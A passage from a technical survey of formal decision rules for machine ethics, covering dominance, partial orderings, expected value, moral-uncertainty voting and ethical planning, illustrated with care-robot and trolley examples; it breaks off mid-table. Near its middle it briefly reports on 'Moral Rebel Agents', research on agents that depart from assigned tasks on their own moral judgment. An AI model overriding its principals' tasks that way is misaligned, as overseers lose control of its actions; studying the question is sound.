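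The definition is less helpful for the two factories on the lake. By the totals given earlier, starting either factory is better if the other starts and worse if the other stays shut. Both choices are therefore permissible for each agent, even though the agents' combined choices may lead to the loss of the village's water. Horty also applies his definition to groups. If the two agents count as one group, keeping both factories shut dominates every other option, so the group ought to do that. But neither agent has an individual obligation to keep its own factory shut, so a designer who gives each agent only its individual obligations will leave out the group obligation that would protect the village's water.

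Dominance also rules out very little, because it doesn't use probabilities. Suppose a rescue would save a thousand people in every likely state, but in one very unlikely state it would save nobody and break a vase. The rescue then doesn't dominate doing nothing, so Horty's rule permits doing nothing.

### Robots that need a proof

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) propose that robots perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic that people have chosen. The three describe Horty's logic as "AI-friendly". They had already worked on making it usable for computer reasoning in *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, a 2005 symposium paper published by AAAI, an association of AI researchers.

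In their method, human overseers first select an ethical code and translate it into logical formulas. They can mix theories, for example by using a utilitarian approach for doses of painkillers and a deontological one for mercy killing. The designers then add formulas about time, actions and other general matters, and facts about the robot's workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. Each meaningful action must first be proved permissible from these formulas. The robot should also perform every obligatory action, subject to ties and conflicts. If the logic can't settle a question, a person takes over, using software that can search for proofs and counterexamples.

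Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proofs to testing because a robot that behaved well in every test may still behave badly in the next case. They also want the proofs to follow the patterns human mathematicians use, so an overseer can read them. This is valuable in an intensive care unit, where a robot might have the power to end a patient's life. But a proof covers only what is in the formulas. If the floor plan is out of date or the code omits a patient's allergy, the robot can validly prove that a harmful action is permissible.

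Berreby and colleagues' program permits an action when it lacks the information to rule it out. Bringsjord and colleagues' robot needs a proof that an action is permissible, so it would refuse to act in the same situation. Because refusing can be as harmful as acting wrongly when a patient needs help quickly and nobody is available to overrule the robot, the robot also needs a proof that waiting is permissible.

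### Rankings without exchange rates

A designer can give some values precedence over others without deciding how much of one is worth a given amount of another. Gervois, Bourgne and Lesot (2023), in *Différentiation des modalités du Bien*, rank actions in this way. In their example, a doctor can either save one patient, which scores 10 for human life, or hand out chocolates to eleven patients, which scores 1 per patient for pleasure. With life listed first, the options score (10, 0) and (0, 11). Adding the scores ranks the chocolates higher, 11 to 10. Under the Pareto principle, neither option ranks above the other because each does better on one value.

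The designer supplies a strict partial order on the values, which may leave some pairs of values unranked. Action o then outranks action o′ if some value favours o, and if for every value y at least one of these conditions holds:

1. o scores at least as high as o′ on y.
2. Some value that takes precedence over y favours o.

If life takes precedence over pleasure, saving the patient outranks handing out chocolates. The second condition lets the doctor disregard any number of chocolates.

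If the designer doesn't rank any of the values, the second condition never applies, and the rule is the Pareto principle. If the designer ranks all the values from top to bottom, the rule is lexical priority. In the care home, routine B is optimal if safety takes precedence over privacy, and routine A is optimal if privacy takes precedence.

Between these extremes, leaving a value unranked can prevent the rule from choosing between two actions. Suppose saving the patient means letting him jump a queue, so the doctor adds fairness as a third value. Saving him scores 2 for fairness and handing out chocolates scores 3. If the designer hasn't ranked life against fairness, neither action outranks the other. The rule then permits the doctor to hand out chocolates and let the patient die because of a one-point difference in fairness, even if the designer left the values unranked out of caution.

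Gervois and colleagues prove that their ranking of actions is transitive and that two actions can't outrank each other. The second property has a short proof. Among the values on which o and o′ score differently, there is at least one that no other takes precedence over. If o scores higher on this value, o′ can't outrank o, because o′ scores lower on it and doesn't score higher on any value that takes precedence over it. If o′ scores higher, o can't outrank o′ for the same reason. These properties guarantee that a finite list of actions always has a maximal one.

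Gervois and colleagues acknowledge that this precedence is absolute. As with the ranked fields in the drone case, even a tiny difference in the higher value decides the choice, so reducing a patient's risk of death by one in a billion would outrank the chocolates. They also note that their model needs a single score for each value, so the eleven patients' pleasures are added together before the ranking begins.

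Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, also rank decisions without numbers. They divide the facts that result from a decision into positive and negative ones, leaving aside any that are neither. One decision is better than another if its set of positive facts and its set of negative facts are both preferable to the other's. A decision is acceptable if it is better than every alternative, unacceptable if some alternative is better, and undetermined otherwise.

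In the trolley case, five people alive are preferable to one person alive, and one death is preferable to five. Pulling the lever is therefore acceptable and doing nothing is unacceptable. If we use the same three verdicts for the care home routines, C is unacceptable while A and B are undetermined. An option is undetermined when it is maximal but not best, and a rule that permits every maximal option would allow it. Separating undetermined options from acceptable ones is useful if a person shares control with the robot, as Bonnemains and colleagues intend, because the robot can tell the person that its ranking does not settle the choice.

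The test is too strict in one respect. Suppose two drugs both cure a patient, but one causes a rash. The positive facts are the same for both, unless the modeller counts clear skin as one. No set of facts is preferable to itself, so the test ranks neither drug above the other, and both are undetermined. An agent following the Pareto principle would choose the drug without the rash.

In their 2018 model, Bonnemains and colleagues start with preferences between single facts and extend them to sets of facts. They warn that the extended ranking may lose the properties of the original, such as transitivity. This can be serious. Suppose one option is better than another if it wins on more values, and three options have these scores:

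| Option | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X beats Y on two of the three values, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Each option is worse than one of the others, so none is maximal, and a rule that permits only maximal options forbids all three.

### Outranking in ELECTRE

"Outranks" has a different technical meaning in ELECTRE, a family of methods for decisions with several criteria that the French researcher Bernard Roy began to develop in the 1960s. Roughly, option a outranks option b if there is enough support for the claim that a is at least as good as b, and no strong objection to it. In the basic method, support is the total weight of the criteria on which a scores at least as high as b, and it is enough if it reaches a threshold. A criterion contributes its full weight whether a leads by one point or by fifty.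 A strong objection, called a veto, occurs when b leads by more than a set amount on some criterion.

Suppose privacy has a weight of 0.4 and safety has 0.6, the threshold is 0.6, and a lead of 3 points or more triggers a veto. B is at least as good as A on safety, so its support is 0.6, and A's lead on privacy is only 2 points, so B outranks A in Roy's sense. C also has enough support against A, but A's 3-point lead on privacy triggers a veto, so C doesn't outrank A.

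Roy's relation means "at least as good as", but Sen's rule needs "strictly better than". Two identical options outrank each other in Roy's sense, so a programmer who used his relation to forbid every outranked option would forbid both.

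## When outcomes are uncertain

Unlike Horty's rule, most rules for acting under uncertainty use probabilities. They also require distinguishing the act that will turn out best from the act that looks best on the evidence.

### The best act and the best bet

Under Railton's objective criterion, the right act is the one that *would* have the best consequences. Hajek explains in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals* why the "would" is needed. An agent performs only one of its options, so only that act has actual consequences, and they are trivially both the best and the worst.

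*Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) gives the best-known case in which this criterion offers no guidance. Jill, a doctor, can give her patient John one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve his illness but not completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure him and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which. Suppose relief is worth 80, a cure 100 and death −1000.

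| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| C | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

Jill knows that drug A never has the best actual outcome, but she should clearly give it anyway. A program that picked the option most likely to be objectively best would choose B or C and kill half its patients.

Jackson judges acts by their expected value, the average in the last column. Other consequentialists keep the objective criterion but add that we ought to *try* to do whatever has the highest expected value. Jill would then be aiming at an act that she is sure is not the best. Both groups would program a medical robot the same way, because the robot can only choose using the evidence it has.

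The objective facts still matter to Jill, because she may be able to learn them. A test that identified the cure with certainty would raise the expected value from 80 to 100, so it would be worth running if its cost and delay took away less than 20 points. But a test that is right 95% of the time would be useless, because giving the drug it indicates has an expected value of only 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1000 = 45. The test would have to be right more than 98.2% of the time for that drug to be a better choice than drug A.

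Many utilitarians adopted expected value to answer the complaint that nobody could use their theory. The philosopher Fred Feldman argues that it doesn't solve the problem. He has a point, because the agent still needs the value of every possible outcome and now needs the probabilities too. A machine can do the calculation only because its designers give it a short list of options and outcomes.

### Expected value and its axioms

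The expected value of option a is:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) · v(o), summed over every possible outcome o

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent chooses a, and v(o) is the outcome's value.

The main argument for averaging is the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose axioms Harsanyi used. Let p, q and r be gambles, and let tp + (1 − t)r be the gamble that gives p with probability t and r otherwise. The axioms are:

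1. Completeness: p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
2. Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
3. Independence: for any t above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q if and only if tp + (1 − t)r ≽ tq + (1 − t)r.
4. Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of them is worse than q.

A ranking of gambles satisfies all four conditions if and only if it orders them by the expected value of some utility function u on outcomes. This function is on an interval scale, so its zero point and unit are arbitrary.

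The theorem justifies averaging a designer's numbers only if they reflect how gambles compare. The 80 for drug A has to mean that guaranteed relief is exactly as good as a gamble with a 98.2% chance of a cure and a 1.8% chance of death. If the 80 came from a questionnaire about symptoms, the designer needs a separate reason for averaging it. Completeness is also a strong assumption, since it rules out cases like the care-home routines, which the staff couldn't rank.

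### Caution, long shots and guesswork

Many people are more cautious than expected utility allows. The economist Maurice Allais showed this with choices between sums of money, and a version with lives works the same way. Option S saves 100 people for certain. Option R has a 10% chance of saving 500, an 89% chance of saving 100 and a 1% chance of saving nobody. Many people would choose S. Now compare an 11% chance of saving 100 with a 10% chance of saving 500, where the alternative in each case is saving nobody. Here many would choose the chance of saving 500. No utility function allows both answers, because they require:

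0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0)

0.11u(100) < 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0)

Defenders of independence ask us to imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each pair of options, tickets 1 to 89 give the same result whichever option we choose, so only the other eleven should matter. Those eleven present the same choice in both pairs. An agent that chooses cautiously in the first pair and boldly in the second will also want to change one of its plans if it learns that the winning ticket is above 89.

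Some philosophers prefer to count risk separately. According to Andrić and Tanyi's *Multi-Dimensional Consequentialism and Risk* (2015), Martin Peterson treats it as one of several dimensions of an act's rightness. Andrić and Tanyi argue that this solves none of the major problems they raise for one-dimensional consequentialism.

A machine that makes thousands of small, independent decisions has a practical reason to maximise expected value, because its average result will probably be close to the expected one. This argument fails for a single decision that could be catastrophic. It also fails if ten thousand hospitals run the same program with the same mistake about drug B, since their errors won't cancel out.

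Maximizing expected value can also favor extreme long shots. Suppose a robot can either save one person for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quadrillion people. The long shot has an expected value of 1,000 lives, so the rule selects it. Continuity doesn't rule this out, because the value is finite.

A designer could cap the utility scale, say at the value of a million lives. A one-in-a-trillion chance of an enormous benefit is then worth at most a millionth of a life, but a robot that has nearly reached the cap will give almost no weight to saving another million people. Alternatively, the robot could ignore any outcome with a probability below one in a million. But a fleet of robots might then take a one-in-two-million risk of killing someone ten million times and ignore the risk each time, even though we should expect five deaths. Applying the threshold to the fleet's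 combined behaviour avoids this mistake, but the designer still has to choose the threshold.

Often nobody has good grounds for any exact probability. The standard reply is that the agent has to act anyway, so it may as well use its best guess. An agent that does this will make the same choice whether its guess of 50% is based on ten thousand trials or on no evidence, which seems reckless when a mistake could kill someone.

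### Choosing without exact probabilities

Maximin picks the option with the best worst outcome. Minimax regret looks at how much the agent could lose by choosing wrongly. If v(a, s) is the value of option a in state s, then:

regret(a, s) = (the highest value any option has in s) − v(a, s)

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In Jill's case, drug A has a regret of 20 in both states, while B and C could each have a regret of 1,100. Minimax regret therefore picks A, as do maximin and expected value.

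They can also disagree. Suppose a robot must deliver vaccine to a village, and the river may flood. The table gives the number of usable doses that will arrive, and the last column assumes a 75% chance of dry weather.

| Route | Dry | Flood | Worst result | Largest regret | Expected doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River road | 100 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 75 |
| Hill road | 70 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 62.5 |
| Mountain pass | 45 | 45 | 45 | 55 | 45 |

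Expected value picks the river road, minimax regret the hill road and maximin the mountain pass. Maximin would still pick the pass even if the river road delivered a million doses in dry weather and 44 in a flood. Minimax regret can change its choice when we add an option that the robot won't use. For example, if we add a boat that delivers no doses in dry weather and 100 in a flood, the hill road's largest regret rises to 60, and the rule switches to the pass.

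A compromise is to use a set of probability functions. One option outranks another if its expected value is higher under every function in the set, and the agent may choose any option that no other option outranks. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) lets users describe chances in words, then converts the words into ranges using a table by the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent. In the table, "probable" means 63% to 87%, and "chances about even" means 40% to 60%.

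If dry weather is "probable", the river road is best throughout the range, because it beats the hill road whenever the chance of dry weather is above 57%. If the chances are "about even", both roads are maximal and the method rules out only the pass. A cautious designer can then compare the two roads' lowest expected values in the range, which favours the hill road (52) over the river road (40). If the forecast is worthless, the range runs from 0% to 100% and all three routes are permissible, so the method gives less guidance when the agent has less information.

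Designers may also let the agent choose the rule. In *MET* (2026), a paper on multilingual moral reasoning, a language model selects criteria from a list that includes maximin and expected value.

### Hypothetical retrospection

Kolker and colleagues doubt that every outcome fits on one numerical scale. They use an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which you choose between an apple and a coin flip for a holiday in Hawaii. The holiday is clearly better than the apple, but nobody can say how many apples it is worth, and offering 1,001 apples instead of 1,000 may not make the apples more tempting.

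In Hansson's procedure, hypothetical retrospection, you imagine looking back on your choice from the end of each possible course of events. You could defend flipping the coin even if you lost, because you had a good chance of something far better than an apple. You would have no good defense for taking the apple and passing up that chance, so you should flip the coin.

Kolker and colleagues' program follows these steps:

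1. Take a list of each option's branches, meaning the courses of events it could lead to, with their probabilities. Someone has to supply this list.
2. For each branch, form the argument that the option was acceptable even though it led there.
3. Compare the branches of different options under each moral principle. One branch attacks another if it turned out better and its option also had better prospects beforehand. For utility, "better prospects" means higher expected utility. For a rule, it means a lower probability of breaking the rule.
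4. Add up the probabilities of each option's branches that no other branch attacks. This is the option's acceptability.
5. Choose the option with the highest acceptability.

One test case is an automated library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system detects that all the other students borrowed the same book. Recommending the book would misuse the other students' data. The student has a 60% chance of reading it if the system recommends it. The chance of passing is 70% with the book and 30% without it, so a recommendation raises the overall chance from 30% to 54%. There is a 5% chance that the other students will find out about the misuse.

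| What counts | Expected value of recommending | Expected value of staying silent | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing +1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing +1, discovery −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing +1, discovery −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Stay silent |
| Passing +1, and a rule against misusing data | 0.54 | 0.30 | Stay silent |

The first three verdicts necessarily match expected value. If one option has the highest expected utility, no branch can successfully attack it, so its acceptability is 1. Any other option has at least one branch that is worse than the winner's best branch, so its acceptability is below 1. With a single utility scale and no rules, the procedure therefore adds a way to explain the choice but doesn't change it.

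The last verdict does depart from expected utility. Recommending the book always breaks the data rule, so every branch is attacked and the option's acceptability is 0. Staying silent is attacked only if the student fails, so its acceptability is 0.3. (The published pseudocode would give 1 instead, because it cancels attacks when two principles conflict, but the choice is the same.) Silence would still be more acceptable even if the book guaranteed a pass. In this case, the rule works much like the constraints that forbid pushing the man off the footbridge.

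The program can also depart from expected value by sorting utilities into classes with lexical priority, so that no number of apples outweighs a holiday. Kolker and colleagues concede that this is hard to justify when the agent gives up a lifetime of daily apples for a remote chance of a holiday.

### When the weights are uncertain too

Designers can be wrong about the weights as well as the facts, whether because a program estimated them badly or because they don't know which moral theory is true. William MacAskill's proposal for the second problem is to treat moral theories like states of the world. Each theory t gives option a a number t(a), its choiceworthiness, and has a credence c(t), the degree of belief that t is correct. The credences add up to 1. The agent maximises expected choiceworthiness:

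EC(a) = Σ c(t) · t(a), summed over every theory t

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) applies expected choiceworthiness to a firefighting robot in a hospital under military blockade. The robot can save either a store of insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Under utilitarianism, which has a credence of 0.6, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0, because the insulin may save many lives. Under deontology, which has a credence of 0.4, the left room scores 0 and the right room 3, because the patient is in immediate danger. Weighting each score by the theory's credence gives the left room an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 and the right room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient.

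The answer depends on deontology's 3 and utilitarianism's 1 being in the same units. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that a theory measured in "micro-utils" would get undue weight, and they doubt that such different theories have a common scale. Large numbers can also let an unlikely theory determine the result. If a theory with 1% credence scores a white lie at −1000, it subtracts 10 points from the lie's total, which could outweigh the other theories' combined support for it.

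Szabo and Modgil also want the credences to depend on the situation. The robot has no time to forecast how long the blockade will last, so they multiply utilitarianism's credence for the left room by 0.1 and rescale the credences. This lowers utilitarianism's credence to 0.13 for the left room and leaves it at 0.6 for the right room. The verdict in this case doesn't change.

In another case, the robot chooses a room that both theories rank lower. Act utilitarianism scores the left and right rooms 1 and 0, and a two-level version of utilitarianism scores them 4 and 3. If the credences in these theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, the weighted totals are 2.2 and 2.61, so the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when we combine the groups, and they don't think it is necessarily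 a fault.

The defence is hard to accept, because the robot chooses the option that every theory it considers ranks lower. A designer could instead leave the credences unchanged and treat the bad forecast as ordinary uncertainty about outcomes, which would lower the insulin's expected value.

An agent that is unsure about morality can sometimes ask. In "Cake or Death", an example by Abel and colleagues, an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. Baking scores 1 if baking is ethical, and killing scores 3 if killing is. If the wrong act scores 0 and each possibility has a 50% chance, baking at once has an expected value of 0.5, killing at once has 1.5, and asking first has 2. The agent therefore asks first, but it would kill the three people if it couldn't ask.

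Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that the example treats killing three people as morally best in one of its states. They add that the agent's good behaviour is incidental, because maximising expected reward is not what makes a policy moral. The second objection seems too strong if the rewards measure moral value. But the example shows that expected choiceworthiness is only as sensible as the theories on the list.

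### Letting theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman look for a method that doesn't need a common scale. They first use expected choiceworthiness to merge any theories that are comparable. The remaining theories then vote, each with influence proportional to its credence. Ecoffet and Lehman train their agents with reinforcement learning and assume that each theory can score every action in every state and that the designer fixes the credences.

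Their first method, Nash voting, works as follows:

1. Each theory starts an episode with the same voting budget.
2. At each step, it casts votes of any size for or against each action.
3. The program multiplies the votes by the theories' credences, and the agent performs the action with the highest total.
4. The program deducts the size of each theory's votes from its budget. A theory that overspends has its votes scaled down to what it has left.

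Training treats the theories as competing players, each of which learns to vote in the way that maximises its own score. In a simple trolley problem, each theory put its whole voting budget on the action it ranked highest, so the theory with more credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. Putting two trolley problems in one episode partly fixed this, because a theory could then score higher by saving votes.

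Nash voting also failed to compromise. In a second problem, the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. With five people in the group, the scores are:

| Theory | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nobody's favourite but is tolerable to both sides. Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never chose it.

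Variance voting, their other method, prevents tactical voting. For each theory, the program takes the expected long-run score of each action, subtracts the average over the available actions, and divides by the typical spread of the theory's scores. It then weights the results by credence and adds them up. If we measure the spread on this one choice, it is 1.7 for both theories. With equal credences, diverting scores 0.39 and the other two options score −0.20 each. Diverting wins as long as the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%. Ecoffet and Lehman instead average the spread over all the situations the agent meets, so a theory has more influence in situations where more is at stake according to that theory.

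The weakness of variance voting is that an option no theory recommends can change the result. Suppose the agent can divert the trolley from five people to one, and variance voting measures the spread of each theory's scores on that choice alone. Utilitarianism then needs more than 50% credence to win. Now add a "doomsday" button, which utilitarianism scores at −300 and deontology at −10. Neither theory recommends pressing it, but it widens the spread of utilitarianism's scores so much that utilitarianism now needs about 89% credence to win. In experiments, Nash voting didn't have this problem. Arrow's theorem implies that no deterministic voting method can avoid such effects and also respect unanimous preferences, unless one theory dictates every result.

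### Planning under several theories

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* extends hypothetical retrospection from single actions to policies in an MDP. Stakeholders rank the moral theories, with ties allowed, and a lower theory can't object to a policy that a higher one prefers. The planner then works in three stages:

1. It searches for policies that are on the Pareto front of all the moral considerations and discards any that exceed a cost budget.
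2. It lists every course of events each policy could lead to, with its probability and its moral score.
3. It adds up, over the theories, the probability of ending somewhere that leaves the policy open to attack. This total is the policy's non-acceptability. The planner picks the lowest, and breaks ties by cost.

For example, the budget prevents an ethical investment program from giving so much to charity that the firm goes bankrupt. The method assumes that the probabilities are known, that moral scores can be added across steps, and that a course of events can be judged by looking back from its end. It also excludes policies that choose at random, such as tossing the fair coin that Diamond wanted.

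In the test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simplest version, if he waits for his next delivery, he has a 60% chance of dying in each of the two hours before it arrives, which gives him a 16% chance of surviving. If he steals at once, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death has a utility of −10, the expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting.

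If we add a theory of equal rank that forbids theft, stealing violates it in every course of events, so stealing has a non-acceptability of 1. The utilitarian can object to waiting whenever Hal dies, so waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84. If these are the only two policies, the method selects waiting, although stealing has the higher expected utility.

The researchers ran a longer version in which Hal has to reach Carla's house, may be arrested and must search for the insulin. With Hal's and Carla's lives ranked equally, the planner chose stealing, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. When Carla's life was ranked above Hal's, it chose waiting. Adding the ban on theft at equal rank raised the non-acceptability of stealing only to 0.237, and the planner still chose it. This is probably because Hal usually dies or gets caught before he takes anything, so few outcomes violate the ban. If so,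 a plan to steal becomes less objectionable because it will probably fail, which is odd.

A rule that permits theft with compensation reduced the figure to 0.147. But that run also ranked Carla's life below Hal's. That change alone had reduced the original 0.109 to 0, so the improvement may have nothing to do with compensation.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) studies a related case, an agent that may depart from its assigned task for moral reasons and repairs its plan as it goes. In a small search-and-rescue simulation, agents that combined utilitarian and deontological reasoning performed better at rescue overall. A version that also tried to stay committed to the assigned task did better at both rescue and completing the task, without breaking more rules.

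## Adding up value over a sequence of actions

Most of the rules so far score one choice at a time, which goes wrong when a good result takes several steps. Suppose a care-home robot has two hours free. It can tidy a cupboard, which is worth 1 in the first hour and leaves nothing useful to do in the second. Or it can spend the first hour taking apart a faulty bath hoist, which is worth −2 because nobody can have a bath, and the second hour putting it back together, working, which is worth 10. If the robot scores each action by itself, it will tidy the cupboard, because 1 is more than −2. Adding up the value over both hours gives 1 + 0 = 1 for the cupboard and −2 + 10 = 8 for the hoist, so a robot that compares whole plans will mend the hoist.

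Lindner and colleagues give this as a reason for judging whole plans. A utilitarian who assessed each action separately could never accept a temporary loss, even one that the best outcome requires. Looking two steps ahead would be enough for the hoist, but not for a repair that takes three steps.

### The final state and the way there

Lindner and colleagues value a plan by its final state s, whose utility u(s) is the sum of the utilities of the facts that hold in it. A plan that ends in state sₙ is permissible if and only if u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′.

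This rule compares the plan's outcome with every state the robot could reach, including states where it misses its goal. Suppose the robot's goal is to serve tea at three o'clock, but in the best reachable state it has stayed with a resident who felt faint and nobody has had tea. Every plan that serves tea is then impermissible. A utilitarian should welcome this result, but the designer has to give the robot a way to drop its task.

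A short plan might also end before the harm occurs. To prevent this, Lindner and colleagues add empty actions to the plan until the last scheduled event has had a chance to happen. In the trolley case, a plan to do nothing therefore ends after the five deaths rather than while the trolley is still approaching. This fix works only for events the modeller has scheduled.

The definition takes no account of how the robot reached the final state. Consider two courses of physiotherapy:

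| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | End | Value of final state | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | −1 | −1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

P hurts the patient at every session but leaves them with a stronger knee. P scores higher on the final state, 5 to 3, but Q scores higher on the running sum, 3 to 2. For pain, the running sum is clearly the better guide, because an hour of agony is just as bad after it has ended. The final state is a reasonable guide when only the result matters, as when a robot builds a shelf and it makes no difference how many times it dropped a screw.

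Lindner and colleagues suggest that the modeller carry earlier events forward with "harm facts", which become true when a harm occurs and stay true from then on. A single harm fact is not enough here. If "the patient has been in pain" has a weight of −1, P scores 5 − 1 = 4 and still beats Q, because the fact is already true after the first session and the next two don't change the score. The modeller needs a counter, which their language allows because a variable can have more than two values. With a weight of −3 on "three painful sessions", P scores 5 − 3 = 2.

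The translation also works in the other direction. If a program scores each step by how much it changes the value of the state, the running sum is:

[u(s₁) − u(s₀)] + [u(s₂) − u(s₁)] + … + [u(sₙ) − u(sₙ₋₁)] = u(sₙ) − u(s₀)

The values of the intermediate states cancel, and all plans start from the same s₀, so this running sum ranks plans exactly as their final states do. With enough bookkeeping, either method can imitate the other. Without it, a final-state program ignores temporary suffering, while a running-sum program may count lasting benefits many times.

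The same choice arises for rules against harm. The do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues permits a plan that injures someone and heals the injury before the plan ends. They note that one version of the rules against harm that Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed in 1994 forbids such a plan.

### Counting each thing once

Suppose a running-sum program adds up the weights of all the facts that hold on each day of a ten-day plan. If a healthy knee has a weight of 5, a knee that heals on the first day contributes 50, and one that heals on the last day contributes 5. These totals are right if the designer meant 5 as the value of one day with a healthy knee, but wrong if 5 was meant as the value of the cure. Changing the length of a step can cause a similar error. A program that switches from daily to hourly steps will count the same knee 24 times as often, so someone has to divide the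 weight by 24.

Combined effects are harder to count. Bourgne (2023), in *Éthique et causalité*, a lecture on ethics and causation, describes three factories that each pour 60 litres of waste into a river, which becomes toxic above 100 litres. Suppose one agent runs all three, each factory's output is worth 20, and a toxic river is worth −100. The plan of starting all three is worth 60 − 100 = −40. Here are three ways of reaching a total from the separate actions:

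| What each action is charged with | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its effects if it were the only action | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| The change it makes, in order | 20 | −80 | 20 | −40 |
| Everything it helps to cause, if all three start at once | −80 | −80 | −80 | −240 |

The first method leaves out the toxic river, because no factory can poison it alone. The third counts the river three times, because any two factories are enough to poison it and so each of the three is a cause. Only the second gives the right total, because its changes add up to the difference between the end and the start, which is also why the final-state sum was right.

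Even so, we can learn little about the individual factories from the second method. The third factory looks harmless only because the second has already ruined the river, and if the two were started in the opposite order, their scores would be swapped. This doesn't matter for choosing a plan, which requires only the totals. Starting one factory is worth 20, starting two is worth −60 and starting all three is worth −40, so the best plan is to start one.

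The order of actions can change the outcome. A robot that sweeps snow off the steps and then spreads salt leaves them safe, but if it spreads the salt first, it sweeps the salt away with the snow. Both plans contain the same two actions, so adding up a fixed weight for each action would give them the same total.

### Plans with simultaneous actions

The early programs of Berreby and colleagues have a successor that can handle such cases. Bourgne, Sarmiento and Ganascia (2021), in *ACE modular framework for computational ethics*, present a program that assesses plans as well as single actions, and allows several agents to act at once. ACE stands for action, causality and ethics, which are its three layers:

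1. The action layer takes the initial facts, a description of each possible event and a plan. It works out step by step which events occur and which facts hold.
2. The causal layer takes this record and works out which events caused which.
3. The ethical layer takes both records, adds a theory of the good and a theory of the right, and returns the permissible options.

Only the third layer contains moral opinions, so a hospital could change its theory of the good without changing the description of its wards. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), lists ACE under both act utilitarianism and the weighing of benefits against costs. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts*, Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues (2022) intend ACE as an "ethical supervisor" built into an agent.

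To see why simultaneous actions matter, suppose two robots can each lift one end of a stretcher. If they lift together, they carry a patient out of a smoky room, which is worth 10. If only one lifts, the stretcher tips and the patient falls, which is worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0, so a program that simulates each action alone will forbid each robot to lift.

In the language Bourgne describes, events that occur together have only the effects that each would have had separately. The modeller therefore has to write the fall as an additional event that happens automatically whenever one end is up and the other is down. This event occurs if the second robot lifts one step late, but not if both robots lift at the same step, because both ends then go up together. This correctly makes the plan's value depend on its timing.

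Bourgne keeps the act-utilitarian rule of the early programs, which scores each action by everything it causes. Adding these scores across a plan would produce the −240 of the three factories. A designer can avoid that by collecting all the events that any action in the plan caused and counting each event once, which gives −40. (Answer Set Programming has the opposite trap. Its sums run over sets, so two different harms of −5 merge into one unless the programmer lists each event beside its weight.)

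### Values about a whole course of events

Some values concern the pattern of events and are hard to express as a weight on any one state. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that should close outside doors immediately after opening them in cold weather. A rule that evaluates only the final state assigns the same value whether the door stood open for a second or all day, if it ends up shut.

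They write each value as a formula of linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

- Xφ means that φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ means that ψ holds at some step and φ holds until then.
- Fφ means that φ holds at some step.
- Gφ means that φ holds at every step.

The rule about doors becomes G((cold ∧ open) → X ¬open), which means that whenever the weather is cold and the door is open, the door is shut at the next step.

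This kind of logic traditionally describes histories that never end. *Time to Reason* (2026) notes that finite histories of any length suit planning better, and uses a "strong" version of X that requires a next step to exist. Grandi and colleagues define X in the same way. Under this definition, a plan that ends by opening a door in cold weather violates the rule, because there is no later step at which the door is shut.

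Each of the robot's values is a formula that is true or false of a whole history, so each plan satisfies some values and violates the rest. The designer sorts the values into levels of priority. At the highest level where two plans satisfy different values, the better plan satisfies everything the other does and more. If each satisfies a value that the other doesn't, neither outranks the other. Grandi and colleagues also define a version that counts the satisfied values at each level. Counting makes such plans comparable, but the result depends on how the designer words the list. For example, splitting "harm nobody" into "harm no patients" and "harm no staff" turns one value into two.

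Their example is a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous. Away from the theatre, the two plans compare as follows:

| Formula | Ask, then move | Horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
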